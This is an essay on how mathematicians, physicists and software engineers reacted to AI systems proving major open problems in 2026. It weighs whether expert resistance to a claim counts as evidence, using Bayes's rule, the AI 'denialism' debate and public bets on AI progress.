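The other body was the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), nine eminent mathematicians including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. OpenAI had approached some of them about joining an external advisory board, and they set up an independent one instead. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) stresses that the members take no money and, apart from confidentiality, have signed nothing that limits what they say in public. The group's first recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. The group first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that nobody else can use. It says companies that have results anyway should release them as soon as possible, with proper citations, readable proofs and an account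 of the problems their models failed to solve.

### The release of 6 October

On 6 October OpenAI published 372 results at once. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, counted 722 papers. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) estimates that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

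In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) lists a dozen results in or near his field, theoretical computer science, and thinks any one of them could have been the result of the year in its area. One is a faster way to multiply matrices, the square tables of numbers that underlie most scientific computing. Doubling the width of the tables multiplies the work by 8 with the method taught in school. For very large tables, the factor was about 5.2 with the best earlier method and is 2^(9/4), or about 4.8, with the new one. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he expected some once people understood the ideas.

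### The exponential time hypothesis and the Riemann hypothesis

On 26 October OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had refuted the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis is about a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. There are 2ⁿ ways to set the switches, so trying them all is hopeless for a few hundred. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that every method has the same basic problem, in that its running time in the worst case grows at least as fast as

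2^(cn)

for some fixed c greater than zero. Better methods could make c smaller, but there would be a limit. Other researchers used this assumption to argue that fast programs for many other problems could not exist, and they will have to revisit those arguments.

In practice nothing changes yet. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's method beats trying every combination only when there are more than 10^10000 switches. (The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms.)

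Impagliazzo and Paturi had the most to lose, but they helped examine the refutation of their own hypothesis. Ryan Williams of MIT, whom OpenAI had asked to lead the checking, recruited them, and 许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that they worked without pay. Impagliazzo found OpenAI's first version completely unreadable, so the group prepared a clearer one before publication.

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. One form of it concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Suppose each whole number x had a chance of 1/ln x of being prime, independently of the others. Up to a trillion, one would then expect about 37,607,950,000 primes. The actual number is 37,607,912,018, so the estimate is wrong by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that for every n above 2,657 the error is less than

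√n × ln n ÷ 8π,

which for a trillion is about 1.1 million. People could check this for one n after another, but no amount of checking covers every n. Mathematicians had meanwhile proved a great many theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and all of these became unconditional once somebody proved it.

The October release had already contained a partial result, which keeps the error below roughly n^(7/8). Nobody had previously proved such a bound with any exponent below 1. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that the company's models had proved the full hypothesis, in a more general form. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take about 600 days. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects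 mathematicians to take years to work out the ideas for themselves. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI both proved a conjecture from the 1970s, a simpler algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

### How mathematicians reacted in October

Two days after the October release, the blog Proofs and Prompts began publishing *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The contributors volunteered, so the collection leaves out mathematicians who were indifferent or too upset to write. It shows what kinds of reaction existed but not how common each was. The same is true of a blog post by Aaronson or a statement from an association that people join because they object to AI companies.

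Xiaolei Wu woke up on the last day of a holiday in China to find that the release covered almost all the major open problems in group theory, Wu's own field. Wu also noticed people claiming that the problems solved in their fields were not really so important, and reported having "already passed that stage". This is the AI effect, and of the October reactions it most resembles resistance, meaning opposition that rests partly on something other than evidence. One test would be to check whether the same people had called these problems important in their September grant applications. Wu names nobody, so the account shows only that at least one mathematician saw colleagues react this way.

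The people who expressed grief, by contrast, accepted the results. Nicholas Williams thought problem-solving ability would no longer distinguish mathematicians from other people, and found this sad. Henry Bradford worried that bright young people would have no reason to spend years learning the craft. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the unique games conjecture, one of the solved problems, for as long as he had known her. Their nine-year-old told her that a robot had "cooked" her. She could at least feel vindicated, since she had always thought the conjecture was true and many of her colleagues had doubted it.

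Other mathematicians objected to OpenAI's conduct. Henry Wilton argued that open problems are a resource the community built up over decades, and that the company had used them up for profit. Wilton also complained that OpenAI named no human authors, bypassed the journals and hid how often the model had failed. The last complaint may have been hasty, since OpenAI had announced that it was publishing statistics on the number of problems attempted.

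The Association for Human Mathematics went further in its *Statements* (2026). "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done," it wrote, and it accused OpenAI of ignoring the main request of the advisory group, AGMAI. Aaronson found the first complaint absurd because anyone may solve a mathematical problem, even a hated corporation. He imagined G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested all those identities. Aaronson is right about that, but the association's second complaint is also correct. AGMAI had asked companies to stop such tests, and OpenAI replied in its announcement that it was important to continue them. OpenAI did follow AGMAI's advice to publish quickly, but only partly followed its advice on how to publish. For example, AGMAI wanted a summary of the model's reasoning for every result, and OpenAI supplied only ten.

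Other doubts concerned the proofs themselves. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of them. Moshkovitz found the unique games paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and said its citations were often irrelevant. She still thought there was a lot to learn from "the aliens". Computers had checked many of the results but not all. Aaronson reported that by 20 November people had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean check and none that had one. The doubters had been right to want more than a company's word, but believing the checked results and waiting on the others worked better than accepting or rejecting the whole release.

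Many people were amazed. Roman Sauer saw that the solutions to two unrelated problems used a trick of his own, from a paper with Sabine Braun. He called the solutions deeply creative and concluded that mathematicians must greatly widen their idea of what they do. Enthusiasts also sometimes claimed more than the evidence showed at the time. One day after the release, when almost nobody had read the proofs, Häggström called it arguably the most earth-shattering event in the history of mathematics. The proofs checked since then have given his claim a good deal of support.

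### Accepting the capability and disputing its value

The association's response to the Riemann proof is harder to classify. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that no human can claim to understand the proof or take responsibility for it, and that no mathematician can confirm "with full certainty" that it is correct. The last complaint applies a double standard. Referees don't reach full certainty about long human proofs either, and journals have printed many that turned out to be wrong. To trust a Lean proof, a person needs to check that the formal statement means what it should and that the checking program is sound, and neither requires reading the proof's 17 million lines.

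The complaint about understanding is much stronger. The association argues that the Riemann hypothesis was valuable because it guided the growth of large areas of mathematics, and that an unreadable proof doesn't advance understanding as the earlier work did. Mathematicians made the same complaint in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check well over a thousand cases in their proof that four colours are enough for any map. No AI company was involved, and the critics had little reason to fear for their jobs. Someone who held this standard then and holds it now did not invent it in response to AI.

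The association's promises are resistance in the ordinary sense, and its members would probably be proud to say so. They don't fit the narrower meaning, because a person can refuse to use AI while believing that it proves theorems better than any human. Such a refusal doesn't depend on what AI can prove, so no new theorem would end it. The association's claim that the October release did not advance mathematics is easier to test against evidence. It will look wrong if mathematicians extract new methods from those papers over the next few years, as Moshkovitz expects.

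Much of the profession has begun to plan on the assumption that its standards must change. In its recommendations, AGMAI asks how a "new paradigm" could keep human understanding as part of responsible publication, now that the person who prompts a model may not understand the proof it produces. On 22 and 23 October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard, and their *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that universities change what they reward and that formal proofs supplement conventional ones. In Kuhn's terms, these people were renegotiating what counts as good work in their community, and they had not settled it by December.

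### Physicists and the Yang–Mills proof

Physicists had their own test on 26 October, when OpenAI released a computer-checked proof about pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The proof showed that the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted it within weeks. In their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relied on. Mathematicians had made similar complaints.

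Physicists probably had less to grieve over. For about fifty years they had been calculating with Yang–Mills theory and comparing the answers with experiments, without a proof that the theory was well defined. The proof didn't change those answers, and relatively few physicists had built a career on looking for it.

Even so, physicists share many of the mathematicians' worries. Sarah Demers chairs the physics department at Yale and is leading work on an AI policy for the American Physical Society. Before the proof, she said in Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026) that the newest models were massively speeding up theoretical calculations. Her research group has funding to try AI agents on an experiment, but she has never typed anything into ChatGPT or Claude, because she objects to how companies used other people's writing to train them. She finds the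 technology both "so wrong" and "so incredible".

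## What resistance does and does not prove

Believers in an AI revolution sometimes cite opposition to it as evidence in their favour, because experts also opposed earlier revolutions that turned out to be real. This is a weak argument, since experts oppose wrong ideas at least as readily as right ones. Showing that particular doubters are in denial doesn't help much either, because it is a reason to ignore their opinion but not to adopt the opposite one.

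### The argument from past resistance

Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Experts resisted the scientific revolutions of the past.
2. Experts are resisting the claim that AI is going through one now.
3. So the claim is probably true.

Both premises are only partly true. Experts on AI disagree with each other, and in 2022 most of the language researchers who answered a survey already thought large models were a significant step towards AGI. The history is mixed too. *They laughed at Galileo* (2008), a post on a University of Richmond physics blog, argues that the establishment almost never ridicules a lone genius who turns out to be right, and that physicists took Einstein seriously almost immediately. The reception of continental drift shows that this goes too far, but outright ridicule of a correct theory does seem unusual.

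Even if both premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because they leave out the wrong ideas that experts resisted. Most of those ideas are forgotten, while the resisted ideas that turned out to be right are in the textbooks and their discoverers make good stories. For example, physicists get letters from strangers who believe they have refuted Einstein, but historians don't count these letters. Cold fusion is an exception, remembered largely because two respected chemists announced it at a press conference.

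Richard (2026), in *The Galileo Gambit*, quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's reply to the argument that resistance to a claim is evidence for it: people laughed at the Wright brothers, "but they also laughed at Bozo the Clown". Richard's own example is Didier Raoult, one of France's most cited specialists in infectious disease, who promoted the drug hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19. The comparison with Galileo came up repeatedly in the dispute over Raoult. Large randomised trials later found that the drug did not save lives.

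Calling the comparison with Galileo a fallacy isn't enough, though. *The Argument Form "Appeal to Galileo"* points out that great scientists use it as well as creationists and global-warming sceptics, and concludes that the proper reply is to examine the analogy. The analogy is loose for AI. Galileo faced a Church that could imprison him, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic together earn more than $100 billion a year. A programmer who distrusts AI, in a company whose managers have ordered everyone to use it, fits the analogy as well as anyone at either firm.

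### A worked example

How much one can learn from resistance depends on how often experts resist true claims and how often they resist false ones. Nobody has these figures, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose that 5% of radical claims are true, and that experts resist 80% of the true ones and 95% of the false ones. Out of 2,000 such claims, this gives:

| | Resisted | Not resisted | Total |
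|---|---|---|---|
| True | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| False | 1,805 | 95 | 1,900 |
| Share that are true | 4.2% | 17.4% | 5% |

The same answer comes from Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(true | resisted) = (0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.042.

So a resisted claim has about a 4% chance of being true, slightly less than before anyone knew what the experts thought. People who argue from past resistance point to the 80 true claims that experts resisted and overlook the 1,805 false ones.

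For resistance to count in a claim's favour, experts would have to resist true claims more often than false ones. In other words, the ratio

P(resisted | true) ÷ P(resisted | false)

would have to be greater than 1, and here it is 0.80 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.84. A ratio above 1 is possible if "resistance" means something more strenuous than disbelief. Experts ignore most nonsense, and may organise against an idea only when it has followers or threatens their work. If they fought half of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones, a claim they fought would have about a 21% chance of being true. That is four times the starting figure, but the claim would still probably be false.

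Opponents' later response to a claim is better evidence of whether it is true than their initial resistance. If a claim is true, its opponents are much more likely to test it and then change their minds, as computer-vision researchers did within two years of AlexNet.

The 5% also applies only when people know nothing else about a claim, and they know a great deal about AI. For example, once a computer has checked a model's proof of a theorem, the number of mathematicians who scoffed at the idea has no bearing on whether the proof is correct.

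### The "AI denialism" debate

Other writers try to explain why some people are skeptical of AI. In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk describes three forms of denial, which hold that AI is incompetent, that it is only a "stochastic parrot" stringing together likely words, and that people overstate its economic effects. His most extreme example is Jia Tolentino of *The New Yorker*, who condemned AI in an essay and admitted she had never used ChatGPT.

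That is a fair criticism of anything she wrote about what chatbots can do, though a person can object to their effects on society without using them. The economic doubts don't belong on Mounk's list, because he concedes that the promised productivity gains had not yet appeared. He and these "denialists" agreed about the facts and disagreed only about the future.

In *The rise of AI denialism* (Big Think, 2025), Louis Rosenberg, who runs an AI company, argues that society is in denial, the first stage of grief, because people fear losing their intellectual supremacy. His evidence of rapid progress is good, but it doesn't support his diagnosis. In a survey from 2019–20, computer scientists gave a 75% chance that AI would be able to write simple programs, such as one that sorts a list, by 2033. In 2025 GPT-5 got a perfect score at the world finals of a university programming contest and beat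 every human team. The computer scientists badly underestimated AI before there was much to grieve over, so people can make that mistake without being in denial.

John Allsopp gives a more detailed diagnosis, aimed at software engineers, in Web Directions' *The Structure of Engineering Revolutions* (March 2026). His main example of an anomaly, in Kuhn's sense, is a technique from the programmer Geoff Huntley. A short script repeatedly gives a coding agent the same instructions, along with its previous output, and the agent keeps trying to pass a set of tests. Nobody reviews the code. By the profession's usual principles this should not produce working software, but Allsopp reports that it does, for about $10 an hour. He then sorts engineers' objections into categories such as "special pleading" and "gatekeeping", which he presents as defence mechanisms that Kuhn identified.

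Some of these engineers are clearly making a mistake. When they tell Allsopp that AI coding tools are unimpressive, he asks when they tried them, and the answer is typically about six months ago. METR's time horizons have been doubling every few months, so experience that old is a poor guide to current models. Other engineers have been pasting code from a chat window instead of using an agent. Allsopp also identifies a double standard, in which people compare an expert programmer on a good day with an old model given a terse request. Similarly, according to an essay in The Philosophical Salon, the view that language models don't work had some logic two years earlier but has become untenable.

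Allsopp's use of Kuhn is less convincing. In Kuhn's account, scientists set anomalies aside whether or not a revolution is coming, so doing this can't show that one has arrived. Kuhn also conceded that a new paradigm's supporters may never persuade the last holdouts, as the philosopher Lydia Patton notes in *Kuhn-Loss, Persuasion, and Incommensurability Again*. He denied that holding out ever becomes unscientific.

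Critics of AI reply that the label "denialist" replaces an argument. In Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*, the lawyer Richard Stevens distinguishes denial, a common reaction to unwelcome news, from denialism, the systematic rejection of established facts. It would be denialism to say that AI systems never improve, but others can check the claim that they make too many errors to be trusted with prescriptions. Calling someone a denialist for making that claim prejudices readers without testing it. Stevens is right about this, although he is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design and has its own reasons for wanting human minds to be exceptional.

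The linguist Emily Bender argues in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026) that critics like her are well aware of AI and are fighting it over issues such as data centres, working conditions and the use of artists' work. This is true of much of the opposition, including the mathematicians who promise not to work for AI companies. She also rejects the business professor Ethan Mollick's suggestion that critics try as hard as they can to make AI succeed at difficult tasks. She has no obligation to test products for the companies. However, according to The Philosophical Salon, *The AI Con* (2025), her book with Alex Hanna, argues that the products don't do what their sellers promise. Anyone who makes that claim in late 2026 has to rely on tests of late-2026 models, even if someone else ran them.

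The label also covers people who doubt very different things. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) applies it to people who doubt that AI is dangerous, which is mostly a disagreement about the future. In 2024 the journalist Casey Newton divided the field into people who think AI is real and dangerous and people who think it is fake and "sucks". Riley (2024) objected in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* that Newton had misdescribed the sceptics.

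The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, fits neither of Newton's camps. He accepts that AI is improving rapidly and rejects dismissals of it as a stochastic parrot. But he doubts that AI will take over its own development within a few years, quickly become superintelligent and transform the world soon afterwards. He adds that the best sceptical arguments concern only the speed and scale of change, and that sceptics must accept that the believers may be right. The word "sceptic" is not very informative if it applies both to him and to someone who has never used a chatbot.

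### Why a diagnosis of denial is hard to refute

Almost anything a doubter says can seem to confirm that they are in denial. In Allsopp's scheme, an engineer who angrily attacks AI tools shows that the old paradigm is in crisis, and one who calmly lists the tools' errors is explaining away anomalies. An engineer who says that writing code was never the slow part of the job is "reframing", and one who asks whether the enthusiasts have built much software is gatekeeping. Engineers would have said all these things even if the tools were worthless, so these responses can't show that the tools work.

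Allsopp answers some of the objections directly. He argues that if code is cheap, a company can build ten versions of a product and see which works, instead of spending months deciding which one to build. That is a good argument whether or not the objectors are in denial.

Enthusiasts often tell disappointed users that they have not learned to use the tools properly. This is frequently true, but supporters of N-rays also said that critics' eyes needed practice. We can tell the two cases apart by checking whether critics who follow the instructions then get the promised result.

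Some doubters offer diagnoses of the same kind. The essayist Freddie deBoer objects in *The Rage of the AI Guy* that Mounk mistakes his own certainty and frustration for proof, which is partly fair. He then explains belief in an AI revolution by dissatisfaction with modern life and a natural tendency to think one's own time is the most important in history. He also guessed that Mounk was defensive because Mounk let AI do most of his writing. Mounk denied it, and deBoer added a note saying he believed him.

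DeBoer also defends the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a correct description of how language models work, whatever abilities they turn out to have. On that reading, no new ability could count against the description, but it also gives no reason to expect a model to fail at any particular task.

Even a correct diagnosis doesn't settle who is right, because the cause of a belief doesn't determine whether it is true. A programmer who hates AI because he fears for his job may be right that an agent deleted the wrong files. At most, the diagnosis shows that his general opinion of AI is not evidence either way. Suppose the experts in the worked example acted purely from habit and resisted 95% of both true and false claims. The ratio would then be 1, and a resisted claim would keep its initial 5% chance of being true. Proving that every expert acted this way would therefore raise that chance from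 about 4% to 5%.

### Bloor's symmetry principle

In *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), the Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor criticised explaining true beliefs by the evidence and false ones by psychology or social pressure. According to his symmetry principle, the same types of cause should explain both. A historian who thinks that national pride contributed to belief in Blondlot's nonexistent N-rays should also ask what pride and ambition contributed to the discovery of X-rays. Critics complain that the principle makes it hard to say why the better theory won, and Olazaran's history of the perceptron has that problem. But Bloor did not deny that the physical world influences what people believe. The principle is useful for studying the debate about AI as long as evidence remains a possible cause of both belief and doubt.

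Money obviously influences believers, since AI companies earn more if customers and investors expect rapid progress. As evidence that the tools make programmers faster, Allsopp quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said that within the company this was "really unambiguous". Allsopp acknowledges that readers may think Amodei would say that whether or not it was true.

Critics have something to gain as well. The philosopher Josh May, in *why smart people make weak arguments*, suggests that AI threatens intellectuals' incomes and status, and that they reward with attention other writers who supply reasons to condemn it. He calls this motivated reasoning. Enthusiasts also have audiences that like to be told they are right, and anyone with a successful book or newsletter on either side would have something to lose by changing their mind.

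Bandwagons can form on both sides. Allsopp treats engineers' early use of AI as evidence, since they began before their employers asked them to, sometimes paying for it themselves and hiding it. This is reasonable up to a point, because people seldom keep paying for a useless tool, but the N-ray episode shows that enthusiasm can spread among experts even when the effect isn't real. In other professions, contempt for AI is the safe opinion, and people may repeat it without having tried the current models.

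Allsopp thinks that professional loss underlies all the engineers' defences. He quotes one with 35 years' experience who said that accepting agents would mean giving up all passion for coding, and he calls this grief. But Huntley, who invented the technique Allsopp admires, said that seeing where it was leading made him want to vomit. Many of the mathematicians who grieved over OpenAI's October results accepted that the results were real. Since grief is common among people who believe in AI's abilities, it can't fully explain why others doubt them.

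### Signs that separate scepticism from resistance

It is easier to observe how people treat evidence than to guess their motives. One good sign is that they say in advance what would change their minds. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, mocked exaggerated claims about AI and ended up making a bet with the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills* gives the terms. Litt would pay $750 if by 2030 an AI could write, on its own, number theory papers that he judged as good as those in the 2025 *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. Otherwise he would receive $250. This was a good bet for Litt only if he thought the chance was below

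250 ÷ (250 + 750) = 25%.

He conceded in August 2026, more than three years early. No AI had yet written such a paper, but recent results, including the ten that OpenAI announced that month, persuaded him that one soon would.

The terms of a bet also need to be strict enough to settle the question. DeBoer has offered to bet that the American economy will stay "normal" until February 2029. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes him as choosing economic statistics because nobody can change the criteria later, as they can with a vague term like AGI. According to *zeshen's shortform*, deBoer wins only if every condition on a list holds. But those conditions allow unemployment to reach 18%, higher than at the worst point of the 2020 pandemic, and productivity to grow by 20% in three years, about three times its usual pace. DeBoer could therefore win even if the economy changed in ways that most people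 would not call normal.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a wager with a clearer threshold. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that inflation-adjusted American output per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. They will measure growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a slump won't count by itself. The break-even probability is 60 ÷ (60 + 240), or 20%, so both sides could think explosive growth is unlikely and disagree only about how unlikely.

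Another sign is that people test current systems and count the results fairly. *How To Argue With Me About AI, If You Must* (Glyph, 2026) compares success stories to a picture of a slot machine paying out, which doesn't show that gamblers make money on average. Anyone who offers an anecdote should explain how they allowed for the known biases of people who use AI. The same applies to stories of failure. DeBoer spent ten minutes looking for an error and got ChatGPT to agree with his false memory of two contestants on an old television show. This proves that such errors happened, but not how often.

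A fair test must also specify the model and its date. In *Quo Vadis, Mathematics?*, the AI researcher Christian Szegedy (2026) compares AI in mathematics to the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, whose twelve-second flight was shorter than a jumbo jet's wingspan. He argues that sceptics who say AI can't form conjectures, build theories or explain its results are describing "last spring's models". He wrote this in October and predicted that the sceptics' description would stop being true within months, so people can soon check his claim too.

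Finally, sceptics keep a record of what they got wrong. Litt, for example, said he had wrongly expected models to do mathematics more as people do, and had wrongly assumed that a model able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models' superhuman strengths made up for skills they still lacked.

The same standard can apply to enthusiasts, and some have met it. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, described how he expected AI to develop up to 2026, and Williams says the scenario has held up surprisingly well. Readers could check it because Kokotajlo attached years to his predictions. These habits don't guarantee a correct forecast. Litt set clear terms, followed the new models and admitted his errors, but he was still wrong about how fast AI would improve.
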